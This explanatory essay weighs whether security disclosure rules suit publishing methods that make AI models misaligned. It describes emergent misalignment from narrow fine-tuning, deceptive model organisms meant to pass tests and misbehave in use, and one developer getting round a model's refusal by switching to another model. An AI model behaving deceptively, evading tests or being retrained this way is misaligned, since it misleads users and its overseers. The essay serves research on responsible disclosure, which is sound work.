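# Computer security's disclosure rules as a model for sharing methods that make AI systems misaligned

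## What is a misalignment recipe, and why compare it to a software flaw?

An AI model is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend and would reject. Some researchers deliberately train models to be misaligned, for example to deceive or to give malicious advice, so that they can study the fault and test ways to detect or remove it. A misalignment recipe is the knowledge someone needs to produce such a model: the method, a specification of the training data, the code and the settings. Anyone who works out a recipe has to decide how much of it to publish.

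Computer security researchers have argued over a similar decision for decades. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used program can announce it publicly, tell the program's maker first, or keep quiet. Each choice has defenders, and the field has developed rules, institutions and a fair amount of evidence about the consequences of each. How much of that experience applies to misalignment research depends first on what a misalignment recipe is and how closely it resembles a software flaw.

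### Making a misaligned model on purpose

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine the strength of the connections in a neural network. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages. In pre-training, a developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, someone trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as radiological images, to improve it at one task. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a small model costs a tiny fraction of that, so far more people can change how a model behaves than can build one.

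Anyone using a misalignment recipe needs access to a model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that the developer cannot recall a released model and that users can get round its safeguards by fine-tuning it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had already fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. It also put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

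Safety researchers use the same technique for a different purpose. They deliberately train an AI model to show a kind of misalignment so that they can examine it, and they call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) explains why such models are useful. A model that deceives well will also evade tests for deception, so a passing result from an ordinary model proves little. When researchers have made a model deceptive themselves, they know the right answer and can check whether a detection method finds the deception. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that a fault induced deliberately might work differently from one that arises on its own. Their remedy was to build many model organisms by different methods and look for what they have in common.

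Emergent misalignment is a good example. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad yet uneven misalignment that follows narrow fine-tuning. In the first experiments, researchers fine-tuned models on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models then encouraged users to harm themselves and stated that AI should enslave humans. The researchers had surveyed experts before publishing, and the experts had not predicted this result.

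The most misaligned open-weight model from that work, though, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built better examples by training models on narrow sets of harmful advice instead of code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions and had another AI model grade the answers. The new models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were coherent in 99% of cases. All nine models they tried, from three families and as small as half a billion parameters, showed the effect.

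People still argue about how broad this misalignment is. One reader of the post objected that going from one sort of bad advice to another is a small change, and that the larger one, from bad code to general malice, was still rare in the open-weight models. The team replied that a model trained on advice such as recommending the wrong vitamin has generalized considerably if it then suggests murdering a husband. The objection affects how alarming the finding is, but the method still makes an ordinary model misaligned fairly reliably and at low cost.

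### The artifact and the recipe

A trained model organism is a finished product of the research, and it carries different risks from the recipe, which is what someone would need to make another.

Anyone who downloads an artifact can run it immediately, with little skill and without having to train a model. But an artifact is one particular model, with the abilities of whatever model the researchers started from, and it will look weak in a year or two. A recipe can be applied to new models. Turner and colleagues' datasets worked across three model families, which is some reason to expect them to work on future models, but not a guarantee, because Google's Gemma models were noticeably harder to misalign than the others. A recipe can also be shared when the model itself can't be. The first experiments found especially strong effects in GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. The experimenters had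 no weights to release, but they could still describe their method.

The original safety case covers the release of the organisms themselves, but not the publication of methods for making them. Hubinger and colleagues proposed only fine-tuning existing models, and judged the models of 2023 too weak to cause serious harm. They argued that as long as nobody released the organisms publicly, the concrete danger was limited to a model influencing its own researchers, breaking out of its datacentre or doing something comparably dangerous from a narrow deployment. But a laboratory can keep its organism private and still publish enough for a stranger to train another.

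Researchers can also publish at different levels of detail. The least detailed version reports only the finding that narrow fine-tuning on bad examples made a model broadly misaligned. Even this is useful to someone with bad intentions, because the result was a surprise, and people search more patiently for something they know is possible. An outline of the method adds the kind of data and training used, without the particulars.

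Sharing the data is a bigger step. Turner and colleagues got their improvement from 6% to 40% largely by changing what they trained on, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in getting the data right. Sharing the code and settings then saves the reader much trial and error. The last step is sharing the weights, which are the model itself.

These layers are not strictly ordered. Someone with the weights but not the data can study the organism closely but can't reproduce the effect in another model. Someone with the data and code can reproduce it but must pay for the training. Turner and colleagues released the code, datasets and models together, which other teams have not always done. The form of a release matters too. Readers worried that scrapers would collect plain-text datasets and that future models would be trained on them, so the team put the data in an encrypted archive and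 printed the password in the instructions, which keeps out indiscriminate crawlers but lets any person open it.

### A simple bug

Security's vocabulary is easiest to learn from a single case, and Heartbleed, from 2014, is simple for a serious bug. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's web servers. The Conversation's *How the Heartbleed bug reveals a flaw in online security* recounts that a contributor named Robin Seggelmann added a feature called heartbeats to OpenSSL on New Year's Eve 2011. With this feature, one computer sends another a short message to show that the connection is still alive, and the second sends the same content back.

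Each message states its own length, and OpenSSL did not check that the length was correct. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent about 64,000, and get back those characters plus whatever lay next to them in the server's memory. That could include passwords or the secret keys that protect the connection. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable.

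The standard terms come from *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), published by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. In Heartbleed, the vulnerability was the missing check. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, such as a program that sends heartbeats with false lengths. A proof of concept is an exploit that only demonstrates the flaw.

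The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, paid or not, which in this case is the OpenSSL project. A patch is the change that removes the vulnerability. OpenSSL's patch added one test, which discards any heartbeat whose stated length exceeds its actual length. Servers remain exposed until the people who run them install the patch.

An embargo is an agreed period in which those who know about a flaw keep it secret, normally so that the vendor can prepare a patch. Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on 21 March 2014. The OpenSSL project announced it and released the patch on 7 April. During those two and a half weeks, only a handful of companies knew about the flaw.

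### One announcement, two audiences

After 7 April, everyone could read the same description. Within 24 hours, all but five of the hundred most popular websites had patched, and attacks had begun. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic records from four sites and found no sign of anyone exploiting Heartbleed before the announcement, then attempts from almost 700 sources after it. Nearly two months later, 3% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable.

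Defenders needed the details as much as attackers did. Durumeric's team had to know exactly how the bug worked to build a scanner that sent servers a malformed but harmless heartbeat and checked their responses. Three weeks after the disclosure, the team began warning operators whose servers had failed the test. They sent the warnings in two waves so they could compare operators who had been warned with those who had not yet been. The warnings raised patching by 47%.

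Like the details of a software flaw, a published misalignment recipe can help both people trying to prevent harm and people trying to cause it. A team building a detector for misaligned models needs misaligned models to test it on. Companies that fine-tune models on their own narrow data need to know that the result can go wrong in ways that aren't apparent from the data, and Turner and colleagues thought the effect widespread enough to be a concern for fine-tuning frontier models. The same recipe would also help someone pass off a harmful model as an ordinary one.

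Some recipes would help an attacker more than others. Emergent misalignment seems of little use to a criminal, who presumably wants a model that obeys rather than one that gives its own user terrible advice. A commenter on Turner and colleagues' post predicted that this sort of training would do little to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker would seem to have much more use for a method of producing a model that behaves well under testing and differently once in use, which is among the model organisms Hubinger and colleagues proposed.

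CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes design decisions as well as mistakes, and in its guide CERT/CC expects AI systems to have flaws that come from training data and training algorithms. On that reading, a model's susceptibility to narrow fine-tuning is the vulnerability, and the recipe is the exploit. The comparison is loose, because an attacker could use Heartbleed remotely against a stranger's server, whereas a person who follows a recipe usually alters their own copy of a model and harms others only by getting them to use it.

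The most obvious difference, however, is that Heartbleed had a vendor. One project could write one fix, and every server that installed it was rid of the bug. With a misalignment recipe, there is usually nobody who can issue such a fix. Fine-tuning exists to change how a model behaves, so a model's openness to change is not a defect that its developer can simply remove. Developers of open-weight models also cannot reach the copies already in circulation, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the resulting risks as irreversible for that reason. A company that sells fine-tuning of a closed model is closer to being a vendor because it can refuse a customer's data, though it is less clear whether that amounts to a patch.

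Computer security has faced this problem before. CERT/CC once had to handle a report that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network's weights, are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the classifier mislabels them. Notifying the researchers who first described gradient descent would not have helped, because they had not put it into any product and another paper from them would fix nothing. The developers who had put it into products were the right people to tell, but there was no ready way to identify them. The guide concludes that the usual arrangement, in which the vendor is best placed to fix the problem, may not suit some flaws in AI.

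The basic questions of disclosure still apply when there is no vendor. CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process in which anyone who knows of a flaw keeps asking what to do about it, and "Who else needs to know what, and when?", until nothing more needs to be done and nobody else needs to know. It adds that disagreements within the security community tend to be about timing, the amount of detail and the audience. Governments are still working on the answers. In July 2026, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up programmes for coordinated disclosure with outside researchers.

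A researcher could share a misalignment recipe with the developer of the underlying model, a few trusted laboratories, a government institute or everyone. They could disclose only the finding, everything up to and including the weights, or something in between. Timing is harder to decide, because an embargo on a software flaw normally lasts until the patch is ready, whereas a researcher who delays publishing a recipe has to explain what the delay is for.

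## What do full, coordinated and withheld disclosure each require?

Computer security took years to settle on coordinated disclosure, which means waiting for a patch before publishing a flaw, and plenty of people rejected it. Some favored full disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw publishes everything at once, and others favored withheld disclosure, in which the finder tells almost nobody. Full disclosure needs readers who can use the details to protect themselves, coordinated disclosure needs a vendor who will write a fix, and withheld disclosure needs everyone who knows about the flaw to keep it secret.

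### Publishing everything

*How do we define Responsible Disclosure?* (Shepherd, 2003) describes an early period in which a close circle of hackers, engineers and security professionals privately shared details of flaws, for good purposes and bad. In 1993, Scott Chasin opened such exchanges to others by founding Bugtraq, a mailing list anyone could join. It became a centre of what Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* calls the Full Disclosure movement. In *FROM THE MODERATOR* (1994), Chasin reminded the list's 2,000 members that it was for detailed discussion of security holes in Unix operating systems, including how to exploit and fix them.

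Users of the Bugtraq mailing list complained that vendors ignored private reports. In late 1994, a group called 8lgm publicly reported several flaws in software from the Santa Cruz Operation (SCO). The flaws let anyone with an account on a machine take full control of it. SCO issued patches, and a security consultant reposted its notice to the list as evidence that full disclosure worked. Klaus (1994), in *Full Disclosure works, here's proof*, pointed out that the patches had taken less than a week and asked how long they would have taken if 8lgm had told only SCO and CERT.

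Another subscriber thought the fixes would have taken just as long. Klaus replied that, according to an SCO employee, the company had had time to fix the bugs but started only when 8lgm said it would publish. Klaus also thought that companies first ask how many people know about a flaw, but admitted that this was opinion, not hard fact. SCO warned in its notice that it had not fully tested the patches, so the speed carried some risk for its customers.

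Klaus also expected administrators to install a patch sooner, and to get the money for it more easily, if everyone on the internet knew about the hole. Strickland (1994) added that people can't be sure a patch has closed a particular hole unless they know what that hole is.

Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that ran Bugtraq by 1999, gave a fuller defence that year in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* Rauch argued that the honest person who reports a flaw is often not the first to find it, and that attackers may have had an exploit for months or years. Rauch also argued that open discussion taught programmers to avoid whole classes of mistake, and claimed, without citing data, that new exploits of one common error, the buffer overrun, had slowed from about ten a week to a trickle. Rauch conceded that publication puts dangerous code into irresponsible hands.

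This defence works only if readers can act before a patch exists, which they sometimes can. Shepherd lists switching off the vulnerable service, blocking traffic at a firewall and writing a rule to detect the attack. Defuse's *Full Disclosure vs. Coordinated Disclosure* adds that users can stop running the software altogether, but they need to know about the flaw to make that choice.

Few people on Bugtraq wanted flaws published unconditionally. Klaus thought a report could count as full disclosure without including an exploit. The list's moderator, Elias Levy, who used the name Aleph One, preferred that people keep a flaw secret while the vendor was making a good-faith effort to fix it, then publish all the details. In July 2002, some subscribers who disliked how the list had changed started a rival, and *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002) promised "unfettered, and unmoderated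 discussions". Bugtraq later went quiet, and Bugtraq (2026) announced the list's revival in August 2026.

### Telling almost nobody

Some vendors wanted only trusted people to know about flaws until the vendors had a fix. Shepherd thought only the vendor really benefited from this, by avoiding bad press, and doubted that anyone could say who counted as trusted.

A better argument for silence was that most people who attack computers can't find flaws or write exploits, but can run a program somebody else has written. Security professionals call them script kiddies. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) reports that Marcus Ranum, who founded a company that made intrusion-detection software, told a conference that full disclosure was creating armies of them. He urged the audience to keep flaws secret and stop writing tools to exploit them. Rauch's point about attackers who already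 know doesn't fully answer this, because full disclosure can let thousands of people use a flaw that only a few skilled attackers knew about.

Secrecy can also be worth money. Internet Security Systems, the company Klaus founded, announced in 2002 that it would tell paying subscribers about a flaw one day after telling the vendor. Shepherd noted that nothing would stop a criminal from subscribing. Exploit brokers buy flaws from the people who find them and resell them, often to government agencies. A flaw loses most of its value to these customers once the vendor learns of it.

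Governments also find flaws, and use them to spy on other states and pursue criminals. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding which to keep secret, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials submit newly discovered flaws that are not yet public, and a board drawn from several departments decides whether to tell the vendor or restrict the information for a time. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that the board weighs defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial interests and relations with other countries. The departments of State and Commerce take part alongside agencies with protective missions. The board regularly reconsiders any decision to withhold a flaw.

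Joyce argued that disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", since rival governments and criminals would go on exploiting theirs. He also thought American disclosures were unlikely to fix the flaws that adversaries were using. That is an empirical claim, and it depends on how often different parties independently find the same flaw. If they often do, a government that keeps one secret leaves its own citizens exposed to whoever else has it.

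A withheld flaw can leak even if nobody else finds it. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published the rules of the process after the government lost control of classified hacking tools, which attackers then used widely in the United States and abroad.

The government published the rules but few of the results. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten of them were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered, so it does sometimes reverse a decision to withhold. The office did not know how many of the 39 had been patched. The number of flaws that officials reviewed is classified, and Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that loopholes let agencies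 keep some flaws out of the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 39 are most of what the government found or a small part.

### The argument over "responsible"

CERT/CC (2000) announced a compromise in October of that year. It would publish every flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed. It would shorten the wait for flaws already under attack and lengthen it for those that needed hard changes, such as a revision to a technical standard. It would not distribute exploits, because in its experience far more people suffered from them than benefited. CERT/CC told those who wanted silence until a fix was ready that researchers often felt forced to publish on their own when they saw no prospect of publication.

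The same year, a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy wrote the RFPolicy, a set of rules that many others borrowed. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* says the policy gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. Shepherd explains that each further exchange renewed the five days, and that the finder could publish if the vendor went quiet. The finder alone decided how much to publish.

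After a year of worms, programs that spread from one computer to the next without help, Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed the security community for giving the worms' writers their "blueprints". Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, pointed out that the worms used published techniques, in some cases with identical code and even the same file names. He thought administrators did not need to know how a flaw worked, just as a person with a headache does not need to know how to cause one. Shepherd disagreed in part, because administrators sometimes use exploit code to find vulnerable machines or test a patch.

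Culp also pointed out that patches had existed for up to a year before some of the worms appeared. This counts against Klaus's hope that publicity would make administrators install patches. But it also means that waiting for a patch before publishing would not have protected the machines those worms infected. To keep exploit code from the worms' writers, researchers would have had to withhold it long after the vendor released the patch.

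Microsoft and five security companies then agreed to leave exploit details out of their announcements for 30 days. According to *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* (Poulsen, 2001), they could still share those details with one another, the authorities and clients who signed a confidentiality agreement. Levy called the group an "information cartel". Marc Maiffret, whose company had found serious flaws in Microsoft's web server, objected that researchers would have to do things Microsoft's way or be called irresponsible. Chris Wysopal, the plan's chief architect, wanted rules as strict for vendors as for researchers. In 2002 he co-wrote a proposed internet standard that would have given vendors seven days to reproduce a flaw and 30 to fix it, with extensions if they acted in good faith. The draft expired that August without becoming a standard.

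Supporters called this middle way "responsible disclosure", which implied that other approaches were irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, published a serious Windows flaw with a proof of concept four days after telling Microsoft. According to CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*, Microsoft and much of the field condemned the decision because users had no patch. Microsoft released one the following month. Chris Hoff of the network equipment maker Juniper Networks said that vendors owed researchers a "responsible response" as well. The more common term is now "coordinated disclosure", which describes the procedure without judging people who don't follow it.

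### One report from start to finish

A coordinated disclosure begins when the finder sends a detailed technical description to the vendor's address for security reports. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, states its deadline in this first message. The team says it normally refuses to share the report with anyone else because wider sharing has led to leaks and slower patches (Google Project Zero, 2019).

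The vendor next has to confirm the flaw by reproducing it, which can be slow. In *Full Disclosure*, Martin (2000) describes a security company that gave a large Unix vendor a full write-up, commented working exploit code and a half-hour explanation by phone. Up to a year later, the vendor was still asking for help to make the exploit work. If a vendor doesn't respond, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to try contacting it.

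Writing the fix is often the slowest step. The vendor has to check older versions and related products for the same mistake, write a patch for each and test that it breaks nothing else. If other vendors used the same code, they need to know too, and a vendor that announces early exposes the others' customers. The finder usually tests the patch as well. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

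The vendor then releases the patch with an advisory that tells users which products are affected, how serious the flaw is and what to do. The advisory normally credits the finder, which matters to people who work unpaid. As one example of a reason not to report flaws, Martin cites a vendor that refused to give any credit after hours of free technical help.

Publication of the details comes last. Under the "90+30" rule that Willis (2021) announced for Project Zero, the vendor has 90 days to produce a patch, and the team publishes 30 days after the patch appears. If the vendor patches on day 60, the team publishes on day 90. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes that day, unless the vendor has promised one within 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

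Some people would prefer to publish nothing even after a patch is out. Project Zero responds that attackers soon learn the details anyway by taking the patch apart. Defenders rarely have time to do the same, so publishing the details helps them check the fix, look for similar flaws and decide how urgently to install it.

### The threat behind the deadline

Nothing in this procedure obliges the vendor to fix the flaw. The vendor pays for the engineers, while its customers bear most of the risk of delay and can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. The finder can put pressure on the vendor by setting a deadline for publishing the flaw, which makes delay embarrassing. This threat works best when it gets the flaw fixed before the finder has to carry it out.

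Martin compared two cases. In 1998 the company RepSec found flaws in Sun's Solaris operating system and asked for a fix within two weeks. Sun wanted a month, and RepSec let its own deadline pass. After two months without a patch, one of RepSec's customers lost patience and posted the details to Bugtraq, and Sun produced a patch within days. In June 1999 another company, eEye, told Microsoft it would publish a flaw in a week and refused to extend the deadline. Microsoft had a patch ready in seven days. Martin had worked for RepSec, and two cases involving different vendors and different bugs can't prove much, but Google's researchers came to a similar view after letting vendors set the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came.

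According to the University of Fribourg's *Project Zero*, Google publicly revealed its Project Zero team in July 2014. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix each flaw, and by late July 2025 they had missed that deadline on only 95 of 2,131 flaws. That doesn't show how many they would have fixed as quickly without a deadline. Changes at individual vendors are better evidence of its effect. One responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google's name may account for part of the effect, and an unknown researcher setting the same deadline might get less attention. The team acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports first, at the expense of those without a deadline.

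When the team publishes without a patch, it accepts some risk to users to keep its threat to publish credible. It argues that the risk is small, because a typical report covers only one of several flaws that an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to supply the rest could probably have managed without the report. It also thinks that attackers find many of the same flaws independently, so withholding is less safe than it looks, whereas Joyce's defence of withholding assumed that they find few of them.

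The hardest question has been how long to give users to install a patch once the vendor releases it. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing on day 90 whenever the patch came out, hoping that vendors would patch sooner and leave users more time to update. Willis reported no significant change in how fast vendors released patches, and vendors still worried about publication before most users had updated. Project Zero added the extra 30 days as a concession to them. Willis expected to shorten both periods in 2022, but Willis (2025) still described 90+30 as the current rule, and announcements of shorter deadlines came only in 2026.

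### What has to be in place

A deadline can put pressure on a vendor only if someone there is responsible for responding and researchers can reach them, which early researchers could not count on. According to an account archived by the University of Fribourg, most software vendors in 2002 had no procedure for handling reports of flaws, or even an email address to send them to.

The vendor must also be able to fix the flaw in a reasonable time. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of processors, and had made only ten such exceptions in 2,103 cases. CERT/CC also allowed more time for hard changes, but extra time doesn't help if a flaw can't be fixed.

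Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. The worms of 2001 spread through machines whose owners had not installed available patches. A delay can also occur earlier, when one company has fixed a component but the companies that build it into their products have not yet passed the fix on to users. Willis calls this the "upstream patch gap".

If a vendor says it can't or won't fix a reported bug, Project Zero publishes the details without waiting for the deadline, because it then considers the bug an ordinary one with no security reason for secrecy. This gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully, and it seems to work for software. But the developer of an open-weight model, told that a certain kind of fine-tuning makes the model deceptive, might have to answer truthfully that it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Under Project Zero's rule, that answer would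 be grounds for publishing the fine-tuning method immediately.

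## How does an embargo work, and what breaks it?

An embargo between one finder and one vendor is simple, but an embargo is much harder to keep when dozens of companies ship the same code, because each of them needs some warning and any of them could leak the secret. For example, one project develops the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but most people get Linux from a distributor such as Red Hat or Canonical, which packages the kernel with other software and sends out its own updates.

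### Who hears first

Distributors receive advance warnings on a private mailing list called linux-distros, whose rules appear in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Anyone who finds a kernel flaw must tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix before writing to linux-distros with a proposed date for going public. An embargo can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Before writing, the finder should consider what distributors could reasonably do in that time. Openwall would rather minor flaws go straight to oss-security, a public list.

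Members may tell only colleagues who need to know in order to fix the flaw for their users. They can't tell customers, and they can't ship even an unexplained fix early, because the fix can reveal the flaw. A member who leaks must alert the finder and the list at once, then investigate how far the information spread. To join, a distributor needs at least a year's record of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because one that takes months would gain little from a week's head start.

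The embargo ends on the agreed date, or earlier if somebody else publishes most of the details. Red Hat discloses immediately after a leak so that its customers know about the risk. Once the embargo ends, the finder must post enough on oss-security for people outside the private list to fix the flaw too. Finders can hold back a working exploit for longer, and Openwall suggests basing the delay on how soon others could write one.

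Openwall normally considers a flaw public once its fix is in a public repository. It makes an exception for recent kernel flaws, because kernel developers often publish a fix without mentioning that it concerns security. In those cases anyone can read the fix, and the embargo keeps only the fix's purpose secret.

### Spectre and Meltdown

A fourteen-day embargo would have been far too short for Spectre and Meltdown. Modern processors save time by starting on instructions before it is clear whether the results will be needed, and these flaws let a program exploit that to read memory it should not see. Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Fixing them involved changes to operating systems, browsers and the processors' internal code, so the group that knew about them grew to include the largest software and cloud companies. The group agreed to publish on 9 January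 2018.

Other researchers, including a team at Graz University of Technology, independently found the same flaws during those months. They also reported the flaws privately and kept quiet. A second finder who cooperates doesn't end an embargo, but the rediscovery is a sign that someone less cooperative might soon find the same flaws.

Work on the fix eventually revealed the secret. Linux developers were publicly making a large and oddly hurried change to how the kernel separates its own memory from that of ordinary programs. On 26 December an AMD engineer posted a patch explaining why AMD's chips did not need the change, and the explanation hinted at the type of flaw. On 2 January The Register, a technology news site, reported that Intel's processors had a serious design flaw. By the next day an outside researcher had reproduced the attack, and the companies published six days early.

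The embargo had still given the engineers who knew about it seven months to work on fixes. The developers of OpenBSD, a smaller operating system, complained that only the biggest companies had been told. Even CERT/CC found out with everyone else, and its first advisory recommended replacing the processor. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not warned the US government because it had seen no sign of attacks.

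### Leaks and rediscovery

The risk of a leak grows with every recipient. Suppose each company in an embargo has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the rest. With 30 companies, the chance that at least one leaks is 26%, and with 100 it is 63%.

Most embargo leaks are mistakes, according to *Dear Open Source Developers* (Bressers, 2026). People handling several embargoes eventually forget a step, because they have to remember who knows what about each flaw and keep the fix out of the public repository. Keeping it out also means working without the usual automated tests and outside reviewers.

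Other leaks are deliberate. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes a case from that November. Semgrep, the security company where Space Rogue works, had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw and was preparing protections for its customers. Another security company published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue says the motive was clicks. Space Rogue is not a neutral witness, but publishing first does bring a security company attention.

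Keeping a flaw secret doesn't stop others from finding it. Two 2017 studies estimated how often this happens. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined about 200 exploits that a private group had kept to itself. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, many of them in web browsers, and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

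The two estimates may differ partly because RAND studied exploits that skilled people had thought worth keeping, and the flaws behind them were probably harder to find than those people routinely report to vendors. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and said nothing, so both estimates may be too low.

If rediscoveries are spread evenly over the year, RAND's rate implies a risk of about 1.4% that someone else will find a flaw during a 90-day embargo. A rate of 20% a year would raise that risk to about 5%. But rediscoveries aren't always spread evenly. Herr and colleagues found that 20% of Android flaws were rediscovered within 90 days. Even so, a vendor could usually expect a flaw to stay secret long enough to write a patch.

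### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux flaws became public eight days apart in spring 2026, and the disclosure process went wrong in a different way each time. Each flaw let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it.

InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that the security firm Theori found Copy Fail, a kernel flaw dating from 2017, after about an hour of scanning one part of the kernel with an AI tool. Theori reported it to the kernel security team on 23 March, and the fix entered the main public version of the kernel on 1 April. On 29 April Theori published the details with a short exploit that worked unchanged on four major distributions. Distributors began shipping fixes over the following days.

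The fix for Copy Fail had been public for four weeks by then, but distributors had no clear warning that it mattered. A security researcher known as Solar Designer pointed out that the kernel team had given severity scores to 168 flaws on a single Saturday. Copy Fail was one of them, and its score of 7.8 did not stand out. Solar Designer asked the team to warn linux-distros directly about such flaws, ideally a week before publication.

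Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, refused. In *CVE-2026-31431* (Greg KH, 2026), he explained that the team could not notify anyone early without telling everyone about everything, and that legal and government agencies had accepted no other arrangement. In a later message, *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026), he added that the team's role ends once a fix is in the main kernel. Nobody leaked anything, but the waiting time was of little use to distributors who did not know what they were waiting for.

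Copy Fail inspired an independent researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, to look for similar flaws, and he found two that together made up Dirty Frag. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), Kim reported the flaws privately to the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public mailing list for networking developers. Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

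On 7 May Kim gave linux-distros the details and an exploit. It's FOSS's *Dirty Frag is a New Linux Exploit That Grants Root* reports that he set a five-day embargo. Someone outside the list published an exploit for one of the flaws that same day, and Kim released everything with the distributors' agreement.

SiCk, who had written at least one of the exploits in circulation, reported in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026) working out the attack from the public fix, which SiCk had read after another developer remarked publicly that it resembled Copy Fail. The episode had looked like a leak from inside the list, but SiCk denied any contact with people under the embargo. SiCk apologised to Kim and noted that building exploits from public fixes is standard practice.

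If that account is right, the five-day embargo was probably ineffective from the start, because its rules bound only members of the list and the fix was already available to everyone else. The harm is harder to judge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft saw limited activity that might have involved either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail. One distributor, AlmaLinux, had updates ready the next day.

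### When a rumour is enough

SiCk does not mention AI, but AI agents make this kind of work easy enough to try on almost any fix. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described the effect in August 2026. Willison (2026) reports that developers of OCaml software had shared a security patch for discussion, expecting at least a few days before anyone tried to attack. Within about ten minutes, a website was receiving attempts to exploit the kind of flaw the patch addressed.

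Websites get hostile requests all the time, so the timing alone doesn't prove that someone was watching the repository. More troubling, Madhavapeddy's own agents found the flaw when he gave them only a rough idea of what it was about. He wrote that he could have been exploiting it "well before the public patch was available" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which accepted it.

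One maintainer's experience with one flaw is weak evidence of how often a vague hint would be enough. But an embargo with many members produces plenty of hints. A distributor might schedule an unusual update, or a developer might ask an odd question in public. In 2017, outsiders took weeks to make sense of the clues to Meltdown.

In May 2026, Linux developers published new kernel documentation telling people to treat flaws found with AI as public, because several researchers tended to find them at once, "often on the same day" (Slashdot, *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*). *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes the rules as they stood in December. The fix for a flaw found with AI goes to the public lists, where it gets automated testing and review that a private fix would miss. The code that triggers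 the bug goes only to the maintainers, and the note with the fix leaves out how to exploit it. For other flaws, seven days is the usual limit on secrecy.

These rules keep a finished exploit private, but they protect less against someone who can rebuild it from the fix. The kernel developers accept that risk because they assume others are already working on an exploit, so an embargo would only delay the repair.

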